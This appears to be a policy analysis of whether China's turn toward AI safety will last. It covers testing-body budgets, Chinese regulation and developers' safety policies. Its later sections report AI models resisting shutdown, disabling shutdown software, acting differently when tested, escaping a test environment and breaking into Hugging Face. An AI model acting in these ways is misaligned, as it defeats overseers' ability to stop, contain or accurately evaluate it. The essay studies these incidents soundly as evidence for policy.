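China therefore has many parts of a testing regime, but they are in separate documents, and most of those that deal with severe risks are voluntary. Regulators could combine them fairly quickly by changing the standard for chatbots. They could also weaken that standard without a public vote, as the disappearance of the passage on weapons shows.

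### What to watch for in Chinese rules

The next important document will probably be a draft AI law or a new safety standard. These developments would suggest that the reversal is lasting, as long as the US still had no federal frontier rules:

- China makes tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks compulsory, with penalties for companies that skip them.
- Regulators delay a valuable Chinese model because it failed such a test. This would be the strongest sign, because Beijing would be giving up some economic benefit for safety.
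- A law requires developers to report serious incidents by a fixed deadline, and officials penalise a large company for hiding one.

If Congress passed similar rules at about the same time, these developments would point to a common turn towards safety instead.

The reversal would be unwinding if Beijing relaxed its pre-release checks to meet its AI adoption targets, or dropped loss of control from new editions of the framework. An AI law that covered only data, content and jobs would be weaker evidence, because China could keep its voluntary guidance on severe risks, but it would support the view that the change was mostly rhetorical. If the US adopted frontier rules while China retreated, the two countries would be moving back towards their 2023 roles. If neither had such rules, both would be dropping safety.

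Another annual edition of the framework, a new benchmark that nobody has to pass, or another promise to speed up legislation would be little evidence that China is making frontier safety binding. Final export controls that closely matched the October draft would not settle the question either. If officials later refused a licence for a frontier model because it had failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that would be evidence of concern about safety, but a refusal based only on the model's size or ranking would not.

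## Money and staff for the bodies that test AI models

The export licences that China proposed in October and the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would stop a dangerous model only if somebody tested it first. Government spending on testing is therefore one way to check whether governments mean what they say about safety.

Funding is a limited indicator of whether the reversal will last, because the sums are small enough that a government could spend them just to look responsible. CAISI, the American testing body, got $10 million for 2026, about half a per cent of its parent agency's budget.

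### Four different kinds of body

CAISI and UK AISI are research and testing teams inside government departments. The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator, and CnAISDA is a network of institutions that already existed.

| | CAISI (US) | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CnAISDA (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $10m for 2026, plus about $5m from a loan | £60m planned for 2026/27 | Part of the European Commission's budget | Work divided among members |
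| Staff | Some of the 93 posts in its agency's AI programme | More than three times CAISI's | More than 140, with over 40 in the safety unit | Many leading staff come from Tsinghua University |
| Legal basis | No law of its own | Directorate of the science department, without regulatory powers | Commission decision of January 2024, with powers under the AI Act | Network of existing institutions |
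| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary, with tests before release | Can demand information from developers and evaluate models, but does not license releases | Unclear |
| Published evaluations | Stopped in June 2026 | Publishes findings, some of which also appear in companies' own reports | Works mainly as a regulator | Come from members, such as CAICT's tests of code-writing models |

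### CAISI's budget

An American budget figure can be the sum the president requests, the sum Congress enacts (an appropriation), or the sum the agency then commits to salaries and contracts (an obligation). It can also be an authorization, which sets how much Congress may give a body later but provides no money.

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025, as it did in each of the previous two years. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's instructions, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

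CAISI's regular funding stayed the same when Trump replaced Biden, despite the change in what officials said about safety. It was also small under Biden, despite his emphasis on testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total for 2026 at about $15 million, which includes part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over two years. When the loan runs out, CAISI will return to about $10 million a year unless Congress gives it more.

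NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $27 million for CAISI, $16 million more than its base of $11 million. In June, NIST officials gave the total as $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, in *NIST Budget Update*). The difference appears to come from an inflation adjustment of about $0.9 million, which the June slides include in the increase.

The extra money would pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive hacking. Their listed salaries are about $144,000 or $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Ten months earlier, at the UN, he had rejected global governance of AI.

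The request is the only programme increase in NIST's budget, which makes it more informative than its size suggests. The administration wants to cut the agency by more than a quarter, from about $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding local projects that Congress added. Quantum research would lose 32% and biotechnology 35%. More than doubling one team's funding amid these cuts shows that somebody values its work.

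NIST's figures for its whole AI programme, of which CAISI is a part, show how far apart appropriations and spending can be.

| NIST's AI programme | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $51.0m | $56.0m | $73.0m requested |
| Obligations | $38.2m | $70.0m expected | $73.0m planned |
| Posts | 81 | 93 | 127 requested |

In 2025 NIST obligated about three-quarters of what Congress had given the programme. The figure for 2026 is higher than that year's appropriation, probably because the agency carried money over. These figures don't show how much CAISI itself spent.

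The $27 million was still only a request in early December 2026, because Congress had not settled the 2027 budget. The House version would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, slightly less than was requested for them. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. Temporary funding lasts until 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

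A House bill would give CAISI a basis in law and authorize $20 million a year for it. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the real need is closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need.

### Britain's larger institute

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) funds UK AISI. In its research plans to 2029/30, DSIT allocates the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* gives the same four-year total, £240 million, from the June 2025 spending review. Actual spending may differ from these plans.

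With inflation at 2% a year, flat funding of £60 million would buy in 2029/30 what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. So Britain plans to continue the work but not expand it, even though there will probably be more models to test and harder tests to run.

Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio fits UK AISI's 2025/26 allocation of £66 million, which is $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. If Congress granted the full $27 million, CAISI would have about a third of UK AISI's budget for 2026/27.

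### Europe's testers and regulators

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so its staff is easier to track than its money. The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. In May 2024, the Commission planned for the office to employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*.

In 2025 the EU AI Office had over 125 staff and wanted to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, but its safety unit still had no head (Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*). In 2026 the Commission said the office had "more than 140" staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). The office has therefore reached its original target but has probably not grown as fast as it hoped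 in 2025.

Only some of these people examine frontier models; the European Commission lists other units for robotics, health and innovation. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and advanced models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

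The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers than CAISI or UK AISI. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and require them to reduce risks. With these powers, a team of 40 could learn things that a larger team without them would not.

### What the renamed institutes test now

CAISI dropped the word "safety" from its name but kept the main tests. Obernolte said the institute had "many of the same functions" under both presidents, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. NIST wants the new money to cover cyber, chemical and biological threats, which were all concerns in 2023.

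Some of CAISI's work has a different purpose, though. It also studies Chinese models and has published a comparison of DeepSeek with leading American ones. Of the requested $16 million, $11 million is for rapid testing and $5 million is for research and published evaluations promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". *Anquan* spending in China covers both content and dangerous capabilities, and the $5 million could also mix the two, on a smaller scale.

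The larger change is that outsiders can see less of CAISI's work. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

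The number of frontier model evaluations that CAISI publishes in 2027 is a convenient indicator. In the budget request, NIST expects eight with the extra money and four without it. If CAISI publishes none, the money may still be paying for useful private tests, but the public will have no way to judge them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) changed less. It still describes its work as testing leading systems before release, advising governments and researching solutions, with more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable, Transformer found several weaknesses credited to UK AISI and none credited to CAISI. The companies choose what to include, so CAISI may have found problems that the reports left out.

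### Why Chinese spending is hard to compare

CnAISDA's budget is not directly comparable with the others because CnAISDA is a different kind of body. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a coalition with its hub at Tsinghua University, and notes that its Chinese name means "network", not "association". The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that CnAISDA was the official host of an event at the Paris summit, but that two of its members, the Tsinghua institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, organised it.

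The members also include Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and CAICT. Adding up their whole budgets would give far too high a figure, since it would include every department of two large universities. Counting only money that went through CnAISDA would miss most of the testing. It would also miss bodies outside the network, such as the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* notes is not on the list of members. Before CnAISDA existed, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* searched public sources for government-linked institutions that did similar work to the American and British institutes. Anyone who wanted a total for Chinese spending would have to search the institutions' accounts in a similar way.

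Even then, the meaning of *anquan* would be a problem. Suppose a state laboratory reports a budget of 200 million yuan for AI *anquan*, of which 120 million goes to filtering content, 50 million to protecting data, and 30 million to tests for weapons and loss-of-control risks. (These numbers are invented.) An analyst who translated the whole amount as "AI safety" would overstate the relevant spending almost sevenfold. If a ministry had paid for the tests through a grant, the analyst might also count the 30 million twice, once in each budget. Spending on the industry ministry's new benchmark would raise the same problem.

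CnAISDA's stated purpose adds to the uncertainty. According to DigiChina, it describes itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with foreign institutions, which requires travel and conferences more than computing power. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its creation "a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI governance" but pointed to "substantial domestic challenges". A large grant to CnAISDA would be a stronger indicator if it came with a list of models to test.

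### The trend since 2023

The figures below use each government's own currency and budget year, so they are more useful for seeing whether a body's funding is rising or falling than for comparing bodies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, enacted (year from October) | Opened after fiscal 2023 ended | $10m | $10m | Up to $10m, plus about $5m from the loan |
| UK AISI, planned (year from April) | Opened in November | Earlier than the current plan | £66m | £60m |
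| EU AI Office, staff | Did not exist | More than 140 planned | More than 125 | More than 140 |
| CnAISDA | Did not exist | Did not exist | Launched in February | Work divided among members |

On these figures, the West retreated from safety much less in its spending than in its rhetoric. That fits the view that mainly the vocabulary changed, at least on the Western side, but not the idea that Trump's election ended American testing. The table has no comparable Chinese series, so it cannot show whether China overtook any other country.

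### Two objections to using budgets

Budgets respond slowly to events. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the law that funded NIST for fiscal 2026 to 23 January 2026, almost four months into the year it covered. NIST made its 2027 request in the spring, before the Hugging Face break-in in July. The first regular American request that could take the break-in into account is for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The delay could be longer in Britain, where the 2025 spending review set the institute's money until March 2030. If the allocation is still £60 million in 2028, that will mainly show that nobody reopened the plan.

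This is a good reason not to treat this year's appropriation as a measure of a government's current views. But governments can move faster when they want to, as with CAISI's technology-fund loan. New money outside the normal cycle is therefore better evidence of a change of mind than a scheduled increase.

The other objection is that a small team with good access can do better than a large one without it. Ten testers who can examine a model before release with its safeguards switched off are more likely to discover that it can help with a biological weapon than 50 who can use only the public chatbot. The public version may refuse to answer the larger team's questions, and doubling that team's budget would not change this.

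Comparing the American and British institutes does not settle the matter, since UK AISI has both more money and a better public record. Transformer reports that in 2026 CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration blocked access to it, yet its results apparently had little influence on the decision. CAISI had skilled staff and access to the model, but more money would not have given it a say in the decision, because no company or federal agency has to act on its findings.

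Budgets are most useful as evidence that a government is not committed to testing. A government that pays for no testers cannot be doing much testing, whatever its leaders say. A generous budget shows only that serious testing is possible, so it has to be backed by evidence that testers have access to the models and publish their results.

### What to watch for in the budgets

The thresholds below are rough judgments. For CAISI, $20 million would be double its regular funding, a larger increase than inflation could explain. At about seven yuan to the dollar, 100 million yuan is about $14 million, close to what CAISI had in 2026.

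| Change | Date | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI gets $10 million or less for fiscal 2027, and China publishes a budget of at least 100 million yuan for tests of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks | End of 2027 | The reversal is lasting |
| CAISI gets at least $20 million for both fiscal 2027 and 2028, and China publishes no such budget | March 2028 | It is unwinding towards the 2023 roles |
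| CAISI gets at least $20 million for both years, and China publishes such a budget | March 2028 | It is unwinding because both sides are stressing safety |
| Britain raises UK AISI's allocation for 2027/28 to at least £75 million | March 2028 | The British part is unwinding |
| CAISI stays near $10 million under Trump, then at least doubles in his successor's first full budget | Fiscal 2030 | It is unwinding, and depended on one administration |
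| CAISI gets $11 million or $12 million for fiscal 2027 | September 2027 | Neither |
| Congress authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI but appropriates no more than before | September 2027 | Neither |
| The EU AI Office fills the 40 posts it has already planned | End of 2027 | Neither |
| China announces 1 billion yuan for AI *anquan* without saying what it covers | End of 2027 | Neither |

An American increase in money and staff would be much better evidence if CAISI also published its eight evaluations by September 2027 and some of them covered American models. A body that reported only on the weaknesses of Chinese models could grow quickly without any renewed concern in Washington about the risks of American models.

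## Whether China stays cautious as its models near the frontier

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published a joint study of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Trump administration had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments about a month earlier, so the ban evidently had exceptions. One test measured whether a model can turn a software vulnerability it is given into a working attack.

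American and British testers were thus treating a Chinese model as a possible danger. Beijing began to stress AI safety when Chinese models were clearly behind American ones, and it may stop as they catch up.

### Two arguments about catching up

The first argument is that caution requires little sacrifice from the side that is behind. If American companies are six months ahead and only they pause for six months, they lose their lead, but if both sides pause, they keep it. This could explain why a government calls for global rules on AI but rejects a pause proposed by American laboratories. On this view, Beijing's interest in restraint should fade once Chinese companies have a lead to lose.

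The opposite argument is that nearing the frontier gives China its own reasons for caution. A developer has little reason to withhold a model that cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. Once a Chinese model can, Chinese hospitals and banks are among the possible victims, and Chinese officials will have to explain why they allowed its release.

In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that American developers, with their enormous computing power, might see risks that Chinese developers cannot, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He concluded that Chinese companies may need to speed up until they can see those risks too. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, so this advice also suits its business.

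The first argument depends on the gap between Chinese and American models, and the second on what Chinese models can do. If both countries' models improve at the same speed, the gap stays the same while Chinese models become more dangerous. In that case, China's behaviour would not change under the first argument but would become more cautious under the second.

### How far behind Chinese models are

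Four estimates from 2026 put the gap at a few months or a few per cent, but they measure different things. Stanford University's AI Index, as Hajdari reports it, compares the top model from each country. DeepSeek estimated its own position in its V4 technical paper, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Epoch AI estimated the gap for open-weight models, and UK AISI estimated it for two Chinese models.

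| Estimate | Date | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 39 points, or 2.7% | The top American and top Chinese model, on general performance |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | One Chinese model, mainly on reasoning and agent tasks |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months | Open-weight models |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Two Chinese models, on cyber tasks only |

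The Stanford figure makes the gap look smallest. If its points are ratings based on users' choices between two models' answers, as in earlier editions of the Index, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. This is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities, because two models can write equally pleasing answers even if only one of them can break into a network. Hajdari also reports a gap of more than 1,300 points in May 2023, which is hard to believe because a 39-point gap of 2.7% implies that the leading model of 2026 scored only about 1,500.

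Epoch AI's figure applies to open-weight models from any country, so it would leave out a closed Chinese model. The British estimate is the most relevant to safety but covers only one kind of danger.

These estimates cannot include unreleased models. Xu said that perhaps only the American companies know how advanced their models are. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public, for example, so a comparison of public models in the spring of 2026 would have understated the American lead. Companies in both countries have also released stronger models since July, so the gap in December may be different.

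The estimates do not show that the gap narrowed during 2026. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months overlaps with UK AISI's estimate of four to seven, and the Council on Foreign Relations thought the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to speed up their own research.

The gap could also stay at a few months for a long time. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a record of a January meeting in Beijing, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said Chinese researchers can usually reproduce a method within months once someone has proved it works. He thought China had too few people willing to bet on unproven ideas. Laboratories that work this way would stay close behind the leaders without overtaking them.

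But Chinese models became more capable. In a 2025 CAISI test, DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 40% of a set of hacking problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 74%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. By autumn 2026 criminals were using Chinese models for real attacks. The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

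### What Chinese developers publish

At the end of 2025 the leading Chinese companies published very little about dangerous capabilities. That December the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that all three Chinese companies got a D or D-minus and that none of the eight scored above a C. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.AI (the international name of Zhipu AI) had no public safety framework, also called a frontier safety policy.

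The same month, DeepSeek released V3.2, which it said came close to the best American models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the accompanying documents. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Transformer thought that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that skipping the tests would still have been irresponsible.

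A year later the companies were doing more, though unevenly.

| Company | Public safety framework | Tests and precautions reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes, since December 2026 | Paid for an outside evaluation of V4 Pro |
| Zhipu AI (Z.AI) | None in December 2025, but a plan for extreme risks was in preparation | Reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights; worked with an outside tester |
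| Moonshot | Unclear | Reduced the cyber functions of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | None in December 2025 | Reduced offensive cyber abilities; kept the weights of its flagship Qwen model private |
| ByteDance | Unclear | Created a safety department and expanded testing |

Zhipu's precautions with GLM-5.3 in August were unusually practical. According to Ding and Anderson, the company warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights, so that they had a chance to fix them before attackers could use the model. There is less evidence about ByteDance. Concordia AI reported the new department in October and Colville reported the extra testing later that month, but outsiders cannot tell from either development what the company found.

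### What outside testers found

Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in late November, is the most detailed case. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that DeepSeek paid for the work and agreed not to change or block the findings. The tests covered five risk areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

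DeepSeek's model had a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its developers and sometimes resisted attempts to shut it down, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). The August version was much safer than the April one, but Concordia AI warned that the improvements relied on safeguards that a skilled attacker could get around. The report came out three months after the August release, too late to affect either release decision.

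In October, another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 evaluations of how a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, behaves as an agent. DeepSeek did not fund or help with the tests. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned of an imminent shutdown, and in 2% when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

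The fall from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task, and Fangcun's researchers drew a similar conclusion. That makes the problem easier to reduce, but it can still cause harm because users will sometimes forget to add the instruction. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found the same ability in other Chinese and Western models, so good results may partly reflect how models behave when they are being checked.

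Tests by state bodies are harder to use. CAICT, the research institute that rated 15 code-writing models in 2025, withholds most of the names from its published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. So customers cannot tell which companies made the high-risk models, and those companies face little public pressure to fix them.

According to AI Safety in China, CAICT compared benchmarks and found that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with national laws and values. In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its benchmark that focuses much more on frontier risks, so the difference may be shrinking.

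### Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published an evaluation closer to the Western kind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

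The laboratory compared each model's results with the yellow and red lines from the framework it wrote with Concordia AI. Under that framework, developers can release a model below the yellow line, in the green zone, with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, its developer should suspend release or development.

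No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and deception, most models were in the green zone, with some reasoning models in the yellow. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they changed people's minds. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, but said it needed more detailed work to be sure.

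The evaluation shows that a Chinese state-backed institute can test for the dangers that concern American and British testers. No model reached a red line, so the evaluation does not show whether Chinese developers would obey one. The cyberattack results also predate the models that CrowdStrike and UK AISI worried about in 2026.

### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on when it will let people download its models. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones separately in each of these areas, so a model that is mediocre overall could still face restrictions if it is very good at hacking.

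Inc. Russia, a business magazine, explains the three levels:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight models in that area. DeepSeek can publish the weights after ordinary checks.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the best open-weight models but is weaker than the leading closed ones. Publication requires further analysis and approval by an internal ethics committee, and may happen in stages.
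- **L3:** It matches or beats the leading closed models in at least one area. DeepSeek cannot publish the weights unless it documents that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

If an L3 model fails, the company can delay it, replace it with another version or limit some of its abilities. It may still offer the model through its website or to other companies' software, because it judges those channels separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not announced that any particular model will stay closed.

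The policy also addresses a weakness in ordinary chatbot tests. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company must test a model without the filters it adds to its online service, since people who download the weights will not have them. A thorough test would also involve retraining the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, as an attacker might. The published accounts of the policy do not mention such retraining.

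A model's level depends on what other companies have released, so it can drop even though the model is as dangerous as before. In a hypothetical case, the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 50 would be in L2. If another company then released an open-weight model that scored 60, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1.

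A company can reasonably argue for releasing a model when criminals can already download a better one, because withholding it would protect few people. But if several companies follow this rule, each can cite the others' releases to justify its own, and the most dangerous model available can become more capable in small steps without any company making a large exception.

In a statement quoted by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. The company decides for itself whether a model has a large enough safety margin, and it can change the policy.

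DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier. If its next model is equally far behind in all four areas, the L3 restrictions will not apply and the policy will have little effect on the company. If DeepSeek catches up in even one area, it will have to choose between the policy and the openness that made it popular. It has therefore promised to become more careful at the point where, according to the first argument, caution will fade.

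### Has a Chinese company held a model back?

As of early December 2026, no Chinese developer was publicly known to have delayed or withheld a model explicitly because it was too dangerous. Alibaba comes closest, having kept its flagship Qwen model closed. But Ding and Anderson give no reason for the closed release, and TechNode listed a smaller open-weight Qwen4 model among its news on 4 December.

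Keeping weights private can also be good business, because customers who cannot download a model have to use the developer's own service. According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek's business customers would depend more on its cloud if it closed its best models. The incentive probably grows as a company nears the frontier, because customers will pay more for access to a model with few equals. Safety and profit would then both be reasons for a closed release, and it would be impossible to tell from the release alone which had decided it.

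Tencent and Moonshot took the smaller step of removing some hacking abilities from models they still released. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training is a good, though not perfect, balance between cost and effectiveness.

Moonshot had a particular reason to act. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI test environment. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, says the model found loopholes that let it reach the internet. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, K3 did not try to break into other organisations. The incident fits the second argument because it showed that a Chinese model could cause the same kind of trouble as an American one. Moonshot has not said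 whether the incident influenced K3.1 Pro.

### What Chinese officials say about slowing down

The Chinese government has neither accepted the American laboratories' call to slow down nor dismissed the danger that prompted it. Asked about the American researchers' warnings on 15 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He also said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and that no country or company could solve the problem alone. He did not say whether the pace of development should change.

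The phrase about equal weight is older than the reversal. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds it in China's 2023 regulation on generative AI and traces the idea to a speech Xi gave in 2014. Webster thinks Beijing wants both open-source AI and control over its risks, and has not yet decided how to balance them. In July 2026 some observers took Xi's praise for open-source AI as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risk, but Webster points out that Xi's next point was about risk and control.

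Official Chinese warnings about losing control of AI have become more urgent since 2024. That year's safety framework treated loss of control as a future possibility, and the 2025 edition added that a model's intelligence might leap suddenly, according to The Straits Times. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance against frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, The Standard reports. In November, the government warned that the most advanced models were already showing "signs of escaping human control" and that this could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt.

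Chinese officials may be as worried about American models as about Chinese ones. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and a cyber model from OpenAI as risks to China's critical infrastructure. If Beijing mainly fears foreign models, it has a reason to strengthen its defences but not necessarily to restrain its own companies.

Chinese developers even use this threat to defend open weights, arguing that security teams need models they can inspect and adapt. Their best example is Hugging Face, which used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after more restricted American models were less useful.

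One project clearly targets systems built in China. The Standard reports that officials have begun drafting a compulsory national standard for the safety of AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first such standard. How much it improves frontier safety will depend on whether it covers dangerous capabilities as well as ordinary faults.

### What Chinese scientists say

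At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, two prominent Chinese scientists rejected the call to slow down. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* summarises a South China Morning Post report on their remarks. The phrase "Chinese Leaders" in the headline could mislead readers, because neither scientist speaks for the government.

Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said "development is paramount" and did not want regulators to hold back AI because of any single worry. A longer quotation on the Russian site 72news.ru is consistent with this account.

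Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with interests of their own. He compared AI to civil aviation, which continues to innovate under strict safety rules.

Both men also supported some limits. Gao would restrict systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Taken literally, this limit might already apply to a model that leaves its test environment or disables its shutdown software. Gong wanted compulsory incident reporting, which neither Beijing nor Washington requires for frontier risks. He also urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has similarly proposed graded risk levels and a shared vocabulary.

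The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, raised a difficulty for Gao's position, warning that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, a rule that restricts only dangerous systems could take effect too late.

These remarks are evidence of what people close to policymakers can say in public. Gao's seat on the advisory committee gives his opinion some weight, but advisers often disagree, and the government had issued its warning about human survival only a month earlier. The remarks also don't show that Gong has changed his mind. In July, in Lin and Chen, *From digital to embodied intelligence*, he talked mainly about sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries, but his interviewers had asked about global governance, not the pace of development.

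### What the timing can and cannot prove

Chinese companies became more careful during 2026 as their models became more capable, while the measured gap with American models stayed at several months. That fits the second argument better than the first.

DeepSeek released V3.2 in 2025 without reporting any safety tests, even though China supposedly had little to lose by being cautious then. This also counts against a simple version of the first argument. Testing, unlike giving a speech, is expensive even for a company that is far behind, so the first argument may explain China's diplomacy better than the behaviour of its developers.

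But other events in the same months may also explain this caution. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in October the commerce ministry proposed to ban exports of AI with strong hacking abilities. Moonshot and Tencent released their more limited models after that proposal, so they may simply have wanted to stay within the expected rules. Zhipu's review of GLM-5.3 came two months before the proposal, so the proposal cannot explain it. Chinese companies that want foreign customers also have a commercial reason to publish safety reports.

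China's first safety framework described loss of control as a danger in 2024, which rules out the explanation that Beijing discovered the danger only after its companies had caught up. The timing does not show what China will do at the frontier, because by most estimates Chinese models have not reached it, and no Chinese government or company has yet had to give up a world-leading model for safety.

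### What to watch for as Chinese models improve

The most useful evidence will come when a Chinese model equals or beats the best American ones in a dangerous area such as hacking. UK AISI's next comparison of Chinese and American models on cyber tasks could show whether that has happened.

These observations would suggest that the reversal is lasting, provided that Washington still put less emphasis on safety:

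- DeepSeek classifies a model as L3, publishes the test results and keeps the weights private because the safety margin is too small. It would be more convincing if the company also limited the model on its own website, where it could have made money from it.
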